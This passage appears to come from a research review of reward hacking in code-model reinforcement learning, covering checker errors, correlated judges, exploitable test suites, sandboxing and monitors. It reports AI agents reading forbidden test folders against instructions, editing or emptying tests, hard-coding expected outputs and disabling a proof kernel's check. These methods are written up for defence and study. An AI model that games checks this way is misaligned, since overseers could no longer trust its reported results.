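The simplest case has one solution of each kind, each with its own adjustable score that determines its probability. Leakage is then −1 and the bias is 2q, so q grows only if it is already above one half. On the median task, where correct and odd-only programs each start at 12.5%, q is exactly one half and stays there. If the odd-only program started at 15% and the correct one at 10%, q would be 60% and would rise, and if those starting values were swapped, q would fall. In Mroueh's idealized training, the ratio between the two programs never changes, but here the gradient increases the share of whichever passing program is already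 more common. In a real network, solutions share parameters, so the threshold can take any value and changes during training.

The share of passing solutions that are wrong, q, can rise even as correct solutions become more common. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 30%, correct solutions rise from 40% to 42% of the output. If q rises to 40% instead, they fall to 36%.

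Moya and colleagues first tested the theory on contextual bandits, simple decision problems in which each choice gets an immediate reward. Correctness rose along with the pass rate when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5. The amount of training needed for harm to appear depended heavily on the starting value of q.

Moya and colleagues then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model passed on 99.4% of test prompts but was correct on only 2.2%. This shows that the mechanism can operate in a real network, but the exploit was very easy to find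 because the prompt supplied it and the researchers had already fine-tuned the model on a mixture with as many copied hints as correct answers.

### Why the training record can't show which passes are wrong

The developer in these experiments would have seen only a rising pass rate. Moya and colleagues prove that better logging wouldn't help, even if it recorded every prompt, solution, verdict and gradient.

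The median task illustrates the proof. Suppose two developers use the same prompt, "return the middle value", and the same three odd-length tests, but one wants the ordinary median and the other wants the high median, which the odd-only program returns. Both the odd-only program and the program that averages the two middle values pass all the tests. The odd-only program is a false positive for the first developer but correct for the second.

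If both developers start from the same base policy and use the same random choices, they get the same programs, verdicts and update in the first round. Every later round is therefore identical too. A monitor that reads only the training record must return the same answer about the odd-only program for both developers, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

The same argument applies to attempts to steer training. An update that makes false positives rarer for one developer makes correct programs rarer for the other. No method that relies on the record alone can guarantee fewer false positives without also making correct programs rarer. This includes a KL penalty, which depends on the policy and the base policy and would be the same for both developers.

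The proof rules out a guarantee that a monitor will succeed, but a monitor can still succeed on a particular task. A reviewer who reads the programs and knows which median the developer wants uses information from outside the record. But a developer can't determine from the reward curve alone how far a run has moved from one Goodhart effect to another, so testing the ordering hypothesis always requires a separate measure of correctness.

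### Correcting the update with audited labels

An audit, in Moya and colleagues' terms, is a check that reveals whether a passing solution is truly correct. They use the results to change the direction of each update:

new update = g − λPh

g is the gradient of the pass rate, h is the gradient of the probability of the audited wrong passes, and λ sets the strength of the correction. P removes the part of h that points along g, so the correction doesn't change how fast the pass rate is currently growing. Since the pass rate is the sum of correct solutions and wrong passes, whatever the correction takes from wrong passes goes to correct solutions.

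Applied to the simple case with one solution of each kind, the correction has this effect if 20% of the output is correct, 30% is wrong but passes, and every wrong pass has been audited:

| Rate of change in | Reward alone | With the correction, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | +0.032 | +0.117 |
| Wrong passes | +0.063 | −0.022 |
| Pass rate | +0.095 | +0.095 |

With λ below about 2.2, wrong passes would still become more common, only more slowly.

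The guarantee depends on three assumptions beyond those already made about the checker and the gradient:

- The group probabilities change smoothly, and both correct solutions and wrong passes keep some probability throughout.
- The audits cover every wrong pass that the policy has any chance of producing.
- The correction keeps enough strength as the policy changes. If h comes to point almost entirely along g, removing that part leaves nothing to correct with.

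Under these assumptions, the effect of the initial share of wrong passes fades exponentially. If training keeps pushing towards wrong passes, some may remain, but a stronger correction lowers the maximum that can remain.

Auditing every pass is unrealistic for open-ended programs. A developer can instead audit a random sample and give each wrong pass it finds more weight, for example four times as much if the sample is a quarter of all passes. The estimate is then right on average but noisier. In the digit task, the correction led to 97.2% correctness when Moya and colleagues audited every pass and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Digit replacement has exact answers, so these audits were easy and free of errors. Auditing a large program may require careful human review, and mistakes in the audits would weaken the correction.

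### Testing the premises

Regressional effects come first, since selection from a fixed policy is enough to cause them, but they don't necessarily fade as optimization gets stronger. With a pass/fail checker, resampling doesn't change the share of passing outputs that are wrong. With a grader that gives scores, noise can do the most damage under strong selection if the errors are heavy-tailed, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang show.

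The premise that causal and extremal effects take a moderate amount of training is hard to test, because "moderate" has no fixed meaning. In Egashira and colleagues' near-miss runs, the policy had saturated the checker after a tenth of the planned training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that planted eight biases in graders. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Biases that had less to do with the task took longer to find. Another study they cite trained policies against a pass/fail grader with ten random seeds, under nominally the same optimization pressure. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly because the policy had switched to empty outputs within about 170 steps.

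*Embedded Agency* gives two reasons to expect adversarial effects to appear last. An adversary has an incentive to wait until testing is over, and a search must be powerful before it can produce adversaries. Gao and colleagues likewise expected no adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because the models were too weak.

Current models can exploit a checker without strong optimization against it. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which 13 frontier models used tools in environments graded by scripts. The models exploited the graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%, although the audit involved no training on those graders. They also cite a study of an attacker that searched for incorrect patches that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying, so most of the exploits it found took only one attempt.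 Because that attacker was trying to cheat, its success rates show what is possible, and ordinary policies may cheat much less often.

The hypothesis could still hold, because these models had probably been through a great deal of reinforcement learning on other checkers, so strong optimization may have happened earlier. If so, the relevant quantity is the total optimization over the policy's whole training history. Counting steps or measuring KL divergence from the start of the current run would miss most of it.

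Small models can also exploit a checker early if they are allowed to change it. Wu and Tang's models succeeded at this from about step 25. In Countdown-Code, a few exploits among the fine-tuning examples were enough to make some models start exploiting the checker.

The weakest premise is that the effects dominate in the same order for all policies and checkers. Gao and colleagues found that overoptimization barely depended on policy size, and they suggest that a larger policy might just be a more accurate model of the human demonstrations it began with. This finding gives the premise only limited support, because they compared just two sizes, and their result concerns learned reward models and probably reflects extremal effects. They also point to earlier work by Pan and colleagues on other reinforcement learning environments, where behaviour changed abruptly in some settings. Policy size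 may have little effect on whether a policy drifts away from a reward model's training data but a large effect on whether it recognizes that a test file can be edited.

Adversarial effects can work through regressional, extremal and causal ones, so the four don't replace each other in sequence. A run can have an adversarial cause and a regressional symptom, so there is no single answer to which effect dominates.

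### Strength, capability and access

A revised account needs at least three variables: optimization strength, capability and access. Capability is what the policy can already do, including whether it can work out how a checker behaves. Access is what the policy can see or change, such as visible tests, an editable test file, or verdicts it receives while still working.

On this account, the dominant effect depends on how capable the policy is, whether it can see or edit the tests, and how long it is trained. A weak policy that cannot see or edit the tests should mostly show regressional effects after a short training run. With longer training, it should drift into errors that are common in its output and spread easily from task to task. A capable policy that can see or edit the tests may show adversarial effects from the first training step.

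The table sets out how each variable affects each effect and what supports the claim.

| Effect | More optimization | A more capable policy | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Wrong share of passes stays roughly flat with pass/fail tests. **Evidence**, from small models | Wrong share falls as more solutions are correct, if b stays fixed. **Inference**, from the formula | Rerunning a flaky test until it passes raises the wrong share. **Inference**, from a calculation |
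| Extremal | Grows. **Evidence**, mainly from learned reward models | Unclear: graders miss more of a strong model's errors, but policy size barely mattered in 2022. **Evidence**, conflicting | Little direct effect. **Inference** |
| Causal | Grows if the rewarded feature is common enough or goes with good answers. **Evidence**, from planted triggers | Depends on what the policy already writes, more than on its general ability. **Evidence**, from few models | Knowing which features the checker rewards speeds up the effect. **Inference** |
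| Adversarial | Grows once an exploit has earned a reward. **Evidence**, from small models with editable tests | Can appear without training on that checker. **Evidence**, from audits of finished models | Makes exploits possible that the policy could not otherwise carry out. **Evidence** for editable tests, **inference** for other kinds |

The capability column has the weakest support. Llama-3.1-8B hardly exploited the tests in Countdown-Code even after seeing examples, while Qwen models of similar size did so most of the time, so general ability can't be the whole explanation. Gupta and Joshi put more weight on the policy's prior, meaning the behaviours it already tends to produce. This fits the results of Egashira and colleagues, whose instruction-tuned model avoided the "python" trigger only because it never wrote the word. Capability and prior are hard to separate because a stronger model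 usually starts with a wider range of behaviours. Some weak policies avoid an exploit only because they can't produce the trigger.

The three variables also leave out the structure of the checker's errors, which Gupta and Joshi rank first. The "Certainly" and "python" runs used the same policy and amount of training, and neither had access to the checker, yet one plateaued and the other collapsed. The variables also omit how much reward the policy can earn honestly. Helff and colleagues found far more shortcuts on hard puzzles than on easy ones, and in Wu and Tang's experiments exploits returned sooner when fewer correct programs could earn a reward.

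The account is more useful for predicting which effects are possible than for estimating how much harm they will do. To estimate the harm, a developer would have to sample the base policy, identify the wrong solutions that already pass the checker, and see whether they are common and share a feature that could spread to other tasks. Even that would miss an exploit that the policy first discovers during training.

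None of the published experiments discussed here varies all three factors together. A direct test would train several sizes of one model family against the same checker, with the tests hidden, visible or editable, and measure the share of passes that are wrong at regular intervals. If the order of effects were the same in every condition, the results would be consistent with the original hypothesis. Existing evidence suggests that the order would change most between hidden and editable tests, but that evidence comes from separate studies with different models and tasks.

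## Checker designs against regressional and extremal effects

A developer can reduce a regressional effect by making the checker more accurate on the solutions the policy already writes. This may not be enough against an extremal effect, because training can produce wrong solutions that the test writers did not anticipate.

### Combining checkers

Suppose a program earns a reward only if it passes two independent checkers, each of which accepts every correct program and 15% of wrong ones. A wrong program passes both with probability 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.0225. On a task that the policy solves 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 50 correct programs and 950 wrong ones, and about 21 of the wrong ones pass. The chance that a passing program is correct is therefore 70%, up from 26% with one checker. A third independent checker with the same error rate would raise it to 94%.

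Real checkers also reject some correct programs, and these errors accumulate if a program must pass every checker. The table assumes that each checker rejects 10% of correct programs and that these errors are also independent.

| A program passes if accepted by | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | P(correct given pass) on the 5% task | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 15% | 10% | 24% | 0.75 |
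| Both of two | 2.3% | 19% | 65% | 0.79 |
| All of three | 0.3% | 27% | 92% | 0.73 |
| At least two of three | 6.1% | 2.8% | 46% | 0.91 |
| Either of two | 28% | 1% | 16% | 0.71 |

The best rule depends on the developer's goal. Requiring all three checkers to agree makes a pass most reliable, which suits selection. For training, Rad and colleagues' model predicts that learning speed under random errors depends on J, which is much higher for a majority vote than for unanimity. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers still disagree about whether developers should prioritize the reliability of a pass or maximize J. If the policy can learn to trigger an error, J will change during training, and a low false-positive rate matters more.

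Accepting a program if either checker accepts it can make sense when one of them mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, as rule-based mathematics checkers do. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which consults a small language model only when the rules reject an answer. TinyV raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. But the second checker has to be accurate. If the rule-based checker and the language-model grader measured on MATH-500 made independent errors, accepting an answer when either approved would cut false negatives from 10.4% to below 2% but lower J from 0.90 to 0.65, because the grader accepts a third of wrong answers. TinyV's developers did not report its false-positive rate.

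Running the same checker twice works like adding an independent checker only if the noise changes between runs. Rerunning doesn't close a fixed gap in what the checker tests. More tests can, but only if they cover new kinds of cases. The median program that works only on odd-length lists would pass a thousand more odd-length tests but fail on [1, 2, 3, 4]. On HumanEval, an 80-fold expansion of the tests lowered measured pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. A developer who can't expand every suite can start with those that accept the most wrong programs. In Zhang's pre-training audit, repairing the 18 worst suites would have removed about half of the false positives.

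### Why graders fail together

A second checker helps more when its errors are independent of the first's, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, which mostly means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The main test used 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

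If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A developer who treats a unanimous verdict as nearly certain would therefore greatly underestimate its error rate.

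Mixing model families hardly helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair came from Anthropic and Google. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. The number of effective votes was also about two on a task where judges chose the better of two responses.

These tasks are not code review, and many of the sentences are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

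Correlation changes the earlier calculation a good deal. If two checkers each accept 15% of wrong programs and their errors have a correlation of 0.391, both accept a wrong program with probability

0.15² + 0.391 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.072

On the 5% task, a program that passes both then has a 42% chance of being correct, compared with 70% if the errors were independent. Training could lower this chance further, because a policy gets the most reward from errors that all its graders share. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested combined judges in reinforcement learning. A test suite and a grader probably make less similar errors than two graders do, since the test suite runs the program and the grader reads it.

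### Wrong patches that pass

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many coding tasks have tests that a wrong patch can pass. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human developers had screened. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches intended to pass the existing tests while behaving incorrectly, and in later rounds it could use the logs of failed attempts. Rajan ran the project's own tests on every patch, and at least one patch passed for 14 of the 49 tasks, which is the 28.5% that Gupta and Joshi cite.

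Rajan has since corrected that figure. On three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed were equivalent to the reference fix, so they were right even though the attacker meant them to be wrong. The share of vulnerable tasks depends on how strictly one defines a wrong patch.

| What counts as a wrong patch that passes | Tasks out of 49 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any passing patch from the attacker | 14 | 28.6% |
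| It behaves differently from the reference on some input | 11 | 22.4% |
| A human reader considers it a real hack | 8 | 16.3% |
| It behaves differently on an input stated in the bug report | 4 | 8.2% |

Some of the hacks were crude. One Django patch returned the fixed value `b'memoryview'` for any memoryview input, and another hard-coded the database name used in the test. Other hacks were partial fixes that a programmer might have written in good faith.

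R2E-Gym is a larger collection of coding tasks for training. Of 16 tasks with usable results, Rajan first counted four (25%) that accepted a wrong patch. The corrected count is two to four, because Rajan had not kept the patches and had to judge them by the attacker's declared strategies.

A stronger attacker finds more gaps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the SWE-bench Verified figure to 57.8% when it could see part of the reference patch, and to 32.0% when it couldn't. In the first version, Rajan argued that ordinary models write such patches too, because 134 submitted systems scored 14.1 points higher on vulnerable tasks. However, randomly chosen tasks could produce a difference that large.

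Rajan also looked for wrong passes in ordinary submissions to DeepSWE 1.1, a benchmark from 2026. The review confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches by five leading models (0.9%) were wrong. This is a lower bound, since a patch counted only if several model reviews agreed that it was wrong. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the benchmark, using other models and a different rule for confirming errors. The true share of wrong passes is therefore quite uncertain, even though two teams have audited the benchmark.

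Attacks can also miss gaps that ordinary mistakes would expose. To test graders of scientific results, Rajan damaged correct outputs in known ways, for example by scaling values, shuffling rows or adding noise. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, although Rajan's one-shot attacks had not beaten any of the five. One grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it accepted a table with its optimum locations missing. Another accepted a map whose values were all 34% too high. To repair that grader, a scientist would have to decide how much error is tolerable.

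### The cost of stricter tests

Developers naturally respond to a weak test suite by adding tests, which they might ask a language model to write. Rajan tried this on 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A second language model read the new tests and judged that they had repaired 10 of the tasks. In a later run, Rajan ran each new test on the reference patch before consulting the judge. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference patch, a defect rate of 61.9%.

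One defective test expected Django's `escape` function to turn codes back into special characters, but the function does the reverse. Another supplied the same argument twice, which raises an error in Python before the tested code can run. The judge had approved both because it read the tests without running them. Two of the six defective tests that Rajan examined closely could never have worked, because the "exploits" they were meant to block were copies of the reference fix, and any test that rejected them would also reject the fix.

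The first version reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat. Rajan later withdrew it because execution confirmed only one of seven claimed repairs. A useful repair test must pass on the reference patch and fail on the wrong one, and the only reliable way to check this is to run it on both. By verifying tests this way, Rajan produced working ones for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data of SWE-smith, another collection of coding tasks.

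A test that rejects every correct solution slows training and also means that any reward goes to an incorrect program, as in ImpossibleBench. Even if such defects are rare, a long suite is likely to contain one. If each test independently has a 1% chance of this defect, a suite of three tests has a 3% chance of containing at least one defective test, and a suite of 105 tests has a 65% chance.

Human-written tests can also reject correct solutions. In a February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found such tests in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The 59.4% can't be extended to the other tasks, because overly strict tests are themselves a reason for models to fail often. Rajan's audit of the same benchmark found the opposite error, tests that accept incorrect solutions. Adding tests can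 fix that error but not the one OpenAI found.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a more recent benchmark, in July 2026. The benchmark's second version followed 404 hours of repair work, but Rajan's attacker still found hacks on 23 of 100 sampled tasks, including a patch for a query rewriter that was just a table of the 16 tested queries. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but Rajan couldn't tell whether it was correct.

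### Tests that follow the policy

For an extremal effect, the timing of new tests matters as much as their number. In the speed-bonus example, the base policy writes the sampling program once in 1,000 attempts, so a developer who collects 64 programs before training has a 6% chance of seeing it. Once training has raised its frequency to 5%, 64 programs have a 96% chance of including it, and the developer can then add a test with one long list to remove its reward. Gao and colleagues' calculation for retraining a learned proxy rests on the same idea. Early stopping instead ends the run before such programs dominate.

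#### Fuzzing before training

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs to expose faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies fuzzing to checkers. The method alters answers to resemble likely mistakes, runs the altered answers through the checker and a stricter one, and logs every disagreement. Developers can then see which errors each repair removes.

A mathematics checker that looked for the first matching number anywhere in the text accepted 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this false-positive rate to 23%, and comparing numbers more precisely cut it to zero. A code checker's false-positive rate fell from 55% to 26% when it stopped counting printed text as a return value, and hidden tests brought it to zero.

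These zeros apply only to the generated answers, and the faults in the original checkers were deliberate. An open-source validator of structured data also accepted none of 80 bad answers, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. The study trained no language model, so it provides no evidence about held-out correctness. Fuzzing before training can also miss errors that only appear later.

#### Attacking programs that exist

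In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that attacks individual programs from programming competitions. It reads a program, runs small experiments on it, and writes an input that might make it fail. An attack counts only if the input is valid, a trusted solution handles it correctly, and the target program fails. Because the expected output comes from the trusted solution, this method avoids many of the defects in Rajan's repair tests.

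On 1,000 problems with conventional output checking, the new tests reduced the false-positive rate from 14.3% to 3.7%, while the false-negative rate rose only from 4.0% to 4.1%. If a policy solves a task 5% of the time, this change would raise the chance that a passing program is correct from 26% to 58%. The real improvement may be smaller, because the agent aimed its attacks at wrong programs that the old tests had accepted, and the evaluation appears to include those programs. A policy's wrong programs may also differ from those of human contestants.

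Shi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with the new tests and, for comparison, with the standard tests. On LiveCodeBench, the held-out check, the model trained with the new tests did better at every level of difficulty. Writing good attacks required a capable model. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of the target programs with reasoning and 24% without it.

*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started instead with programs written by eight open models, each of which wrote eight solutions to every problem. A language model then read some of these solutions and their test results, and wrote tests to cover cases the suite had missed or to tell similar programs apart. Over three rounds, the average suite grew from about 11 tests to 35, and the share of solutions that passed fell from 43.8% to 31.2%.

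Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower pass rate doesn't prove that the tests improved, since defective tests would lower it too. They tried to remove defective tests by discarding any that fewer than 10% of the solutions passed. But this also discards a valid test that only the six best of 64 solutions pass, so the suite can still miss a mistake that nearly all the models make.

Training on the result raised Qwen3-4B's average score on four coding benchmarks by 4.2 points. Any reasonable tests would probably have produced some of that gain. More rounds of test writing gave better results, which is more direct evidence that the stronger tests helped. Neither Ruan and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues renewed the tests during training. The gains could therefore come from closing ordinary gaps, and they don't show that either method prevents an extremal effect.

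#### Checkers that change during training

*Code-A1* (2026) describes a way to renew tests continuously. One model writes programs, and training rewards a second model for writing tests that those programs fail. The test writer sees the current programs, so it can respond to a new kind of error as soon as it appears. Using separate models also avoids a problem with self-play, in which a model that can see its own program has an incentive to write easy tests for it. However, the test writer could also make programs fail by writing invalid tests, so each test is checked against a trusted solution before it earns a reward.

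In a hacker–fixer loop, one model attacks a checker, another repairs it, and the attacker tries again. Rajan cites such a loop by a team that includes two of ImpossibleBench's creators. The team found that 323 of 1,968 tasks were hackable, and repairs cut the attack success rate from 69.9% to 12.1%. These figures measure resistance to the loop's attacker, and a policy trained on the repaired tasks could still find a gap that the attacker never tried. The repaired checkers also need testing for false negatives (correct solutions that they reject), since a checker that rejects everything would stop every attack.

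### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker is about as close as a developer can get to a noise-free checker. In Lean, a widely used proof language, a small program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. Gupta and Joshi mention an earlier survey that presents verifiable rewards as practically immune to reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy can't trick a compiler or proof checker.

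But the kernel checks only the formal statement, and someone has to translate the intended problem into that statement. Suppose a developer defines a median as an element for which at least half of the list is no larger and at least half is no smaller. The number 3 satisfies this definition for [1, 2, 3, 4], since three elements are no larger and two are no smaller. One can therefore prove that the odd-only program always returns a median, although the developer wanted 2.5 for this list. Rerunning the kernel or adding a second proof checker would not help, because the proof is valid.

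Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. Automated checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically certified. The certified faults included false statements with a counterexample, unsound axioms, and statements that are true only because nothing meets their conditions, such as a claim about every number that is both even and odd. The audit also found missing assumptions, simplified problems and wrong translations, which are harder for software to confirm.

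These faults can raise a prover's score, because it gets credit for an empty statement without solving the intended problem, or lower it, because no prover can prove a false statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues confirmed both effects on reported scores using corrected subsets. In training, an empty statement could be a worse source of reward than a weak test, because the prover can earn the reward without doing the intended mathematics.

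The software around the kernel can also fail. In one Lean task from Terminal-Bench 4.1, Rajan's attacker passed by writing a custom proof command that disabled the kernel's type check.

Training can still work when translation is imperfect. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates a policy's most common answer into a formal statement and rewards that answer only if a prover can prove the statement. The system's precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Training with this reward roughly matched training with the true answers for three models. In one comparison, the averages over nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56.

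## Checker designs against causal and adversarial effects

Adding tests helps only if the model can't bypass them. Suppose a median function must pass 105 tests instead of three, but the model can edit the test file. Emptying the file takes the same effort in both cases, and every program then passes. If the model can only read the tests, it can write a program that stores the expected answers, and a longer suite makes that program longer. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of this kind for SpecBench's compiler task.

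Adding lint rules does not help against a causal effect. If the developer adds a rule that requires an example in each docstring, the policy learns to write examples. Combining independent checkers makes a pass more reliable, but a policy can learn to satisfy every lint rule without fixing anything.

### Rewarding what a program does

A developer can counter a causal effect by rewarding the behaviour itself. For example, a checker can run the median function and compare its output with the right answer. If the model's task is to write tests, the developer can plant faults in a program and reward the model when its tests catch them, which coverage doesn't measure.

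Behaviour is harder to measure for a web page, where the goal includes layout and interaction. *The Verification Horizon*, a study from June 2026 by the team at Alibaba that develops the Qwen models, compares several graders for this task. The static ones looked at screenshots, source code or both, and models trained on their scores wrote longer and longer styling and scripting code. The interactive one works in three steps:

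1. A planner lists actions that a user might take, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A language model scores the recording against a checklist.

Training with the interactive grader as the reward led to higher test scores than training with the static ones, and code length stayed stable. The team also used the interactive grader to choose among four attempts per task and fine-tuned a model on the selected pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

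The planner chooses all its actions before it sees any result, so a page can still fail on an action the planner left out. Padding could still influence the grader because it receives the source code as well as the recording. Any test of behaviour covers only a sample, so a developer who replaces a linter with tests removes a causal effect but leaves some behaviour unchecked.

### Linters as gates

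A developer who wants clean code as well as correct code can use the linter to set a minimum condition that a program must meet before it receives any reward, instead of a score that the policy can keep raising.

Suppose a policy writes eight programs to compute a median, and the tests catch all the wrong ones. The table compares the programs' GRPO advantages under three rewards. The first gives one point for passing the tests and one for having no lint warnings. The second gives one point only to programs that meet both conditions. The third works like the second, but its linter reports only serious faults, such as an undefined variable, and none of the eight programs has one.

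| Program | Number | Points added together | Gate on all warnings | Gate on serious faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no warnings | 2 | +1.46 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Correct, style warnings | 2 | −0.21 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, no warnings | 3 | −0.21 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, style warnings | 1 | −1.88 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

If the checker adds the points together, a tidy wrong program scores as well as an untidy correct one, and tidying alone raises a wrong program's score a lot. With either gate, tidying a wrong program earns nothing. But the strict gate also fails a correct program that has a style fault. The gate on serious faults avoids this, so a developer should probably gate only on faults that would justify rejecting the program anyway.

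A gate can't improve the tests, and the odd-only program would clear all three. The policy may also clear the gate by switching warnings off. To prevent this, the developer can count each suppressed warning as a warning and keep the linter's settings where the policy can't change them. This case for gates rests on arithmetic rather than a training run. Yao and colleagues found that adding static analysis to unit tests usually lowered correctness somewhat, and a gate might also lower it.

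### Varying the surface

A developer can also change features that shouldn't matter and reward an answer only if it still passes, as with the renamed train puzzles. If the grader reads programs, a script can first strip the comments, rename the variables and standardize the layout, so that a confident docstring can't affect the reward.

The variation can instead go into the grader's training. Gupta and Joshi describe graders that learned from truncated solutions labelled as wrong. These graders accepted empty openers such as "Thought process:" only 0.1% of the time, although nobody had trained a policy against the graders. Another team fine-tuned a grader on phrases that had fooled it and then used it in training. Across ten runs, average false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses seen with the original grader did not recur. But the fine-tuning protected graders much less well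 against new phrases, and a new search found some that the hardened graders accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

The variation must also not change how well the solution meets the goal. A language model that rephrases a solution may repair a mistake or introduce one. Stripping comments would be wrong if the developer's goal included good documentation.

### Keeping the solver away from the tests

The usual first step against adversarial effects is to separate the solver from the checker. The model works in one environment and hands over only its solution. A second environment, which the model can't reach, restores the original tests and settings, runs the tests and returns the verdict, so anything the model did to its own copy of the tests doesn't affect the verdict. The first environment should also leave out the expected outputs, the scoring code and the reference solution.

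A submitted program that runs in the same process as the tests may interfere with them. It is safer to run the program separately and compare its outputs from outside. The model may also find answers on the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes training frontier models in sandboxes and virtual machines without live internet access, while teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out.

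Asking the model not to look at the solution or tests is a weaker defence. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put the reference solution and tests for 89 terminal tasks in a folder the agent could open. File watchers logged every access, so detecting it did not require a grader. The table shows how often two of the five agents opened the planted files.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
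|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the realistic case, because a developer who knew about a leak would close it. A GLM-5.2 agent, told not to read the folder's contents, reasoned that it could still run the scripts there. The rates without any instruction are harder to interpret, because some agents may just have been exploring. The folder's readme explained what the files were for but didn't explicitly forbid opening them. Claude Opus 5 read the tests on one task and said so in its final report.

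The monitors detect only use of the planted files, so the measured rates are lower bounds on the rate of all exploits. Good behaviour around one trap also doesn't predict much about behaviour around another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted several kinds of trap in text games. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solutions, but it exploited planted bugs in 28% of its runs.

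After separation, a developer still needs a held-out check. That check can't detect whether the model copied an official fix from the internet, because the official fix passes any test. Only a review of how the model reached the solution can reveal the copying.

### Leaks and shortcuts in the Qwen study

The Qwen team built such a review for coding tasks taken from real software projects. The team had already removed later commits, which might contain the fix, and had switched off the network where a task didn't need it. It then reviewed the agent's actions during training and sorted suspicious behaviour into cases where the environment leaks something useful, such as a visible test, and cases where the agent looks for a solution elsewhere.

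| Group | Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | | 100% | 60.0% |
| Environment leak | Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Environment leak | Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Environment leak | Changing the test setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Environment leak | Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Environment leak | Choosing a fix by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
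| Sought shortcut | Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Sought shortcut | Looking up the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |

The team concludes that closing leaks had reduced the advantage agents gained from them, while retrieving a solution still helped. The second conclusion is more convincing than the first. Agents may fall back on visible tests or the test setup when a task is too hard for them, which would lower the pass rate of those attempts even if the trick sometimes worked. In Roth and colleagues' terminal tasks, agents opened the planted files more often on harder tasks. It would be fairer to compare attempts at the same task with and without the behaviour. The correlations are also tiny, at most 0.113 in absolute value, where 1 is a perfect association.

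The categories are also broad. In one example of tampering with tests, the agent had been told not to modify any tests, so it put its own test of the bug in a new file.

#### Judging the tasks

The team's first countermeasure was a task-quality judge, an agent that checks before training whether a task's instruction is clear and its tests match the instruction. One task's whole instruction was "do-while loop", but its tests also required an unrelated operator. Another task had a test that required a spelling mistake in the program's output. If a model can pass such tests only by finding out what they check, training may reward it for studying the tests, so better tasks could also reduce adversarial behaviour.

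The version that best judged whether tests matched instructions had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 81% on that question and 91% on clarity, measured against human labels. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

#### Monitoring the attempts

The second countermeasure was a monitor that read the full record of each attempt, including commands, network use and edited files. The monitor penalized the agent if the record matched a listed pattern, such as opening the original fix. Periodically, a reviewing agent read recent attempts and added new shortcuts to the list.

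The published figures compare training with and without the monitor. The paper's introduction credits the monitor and the task-quality judge together, but the figures don't show the judge's separate contribution.

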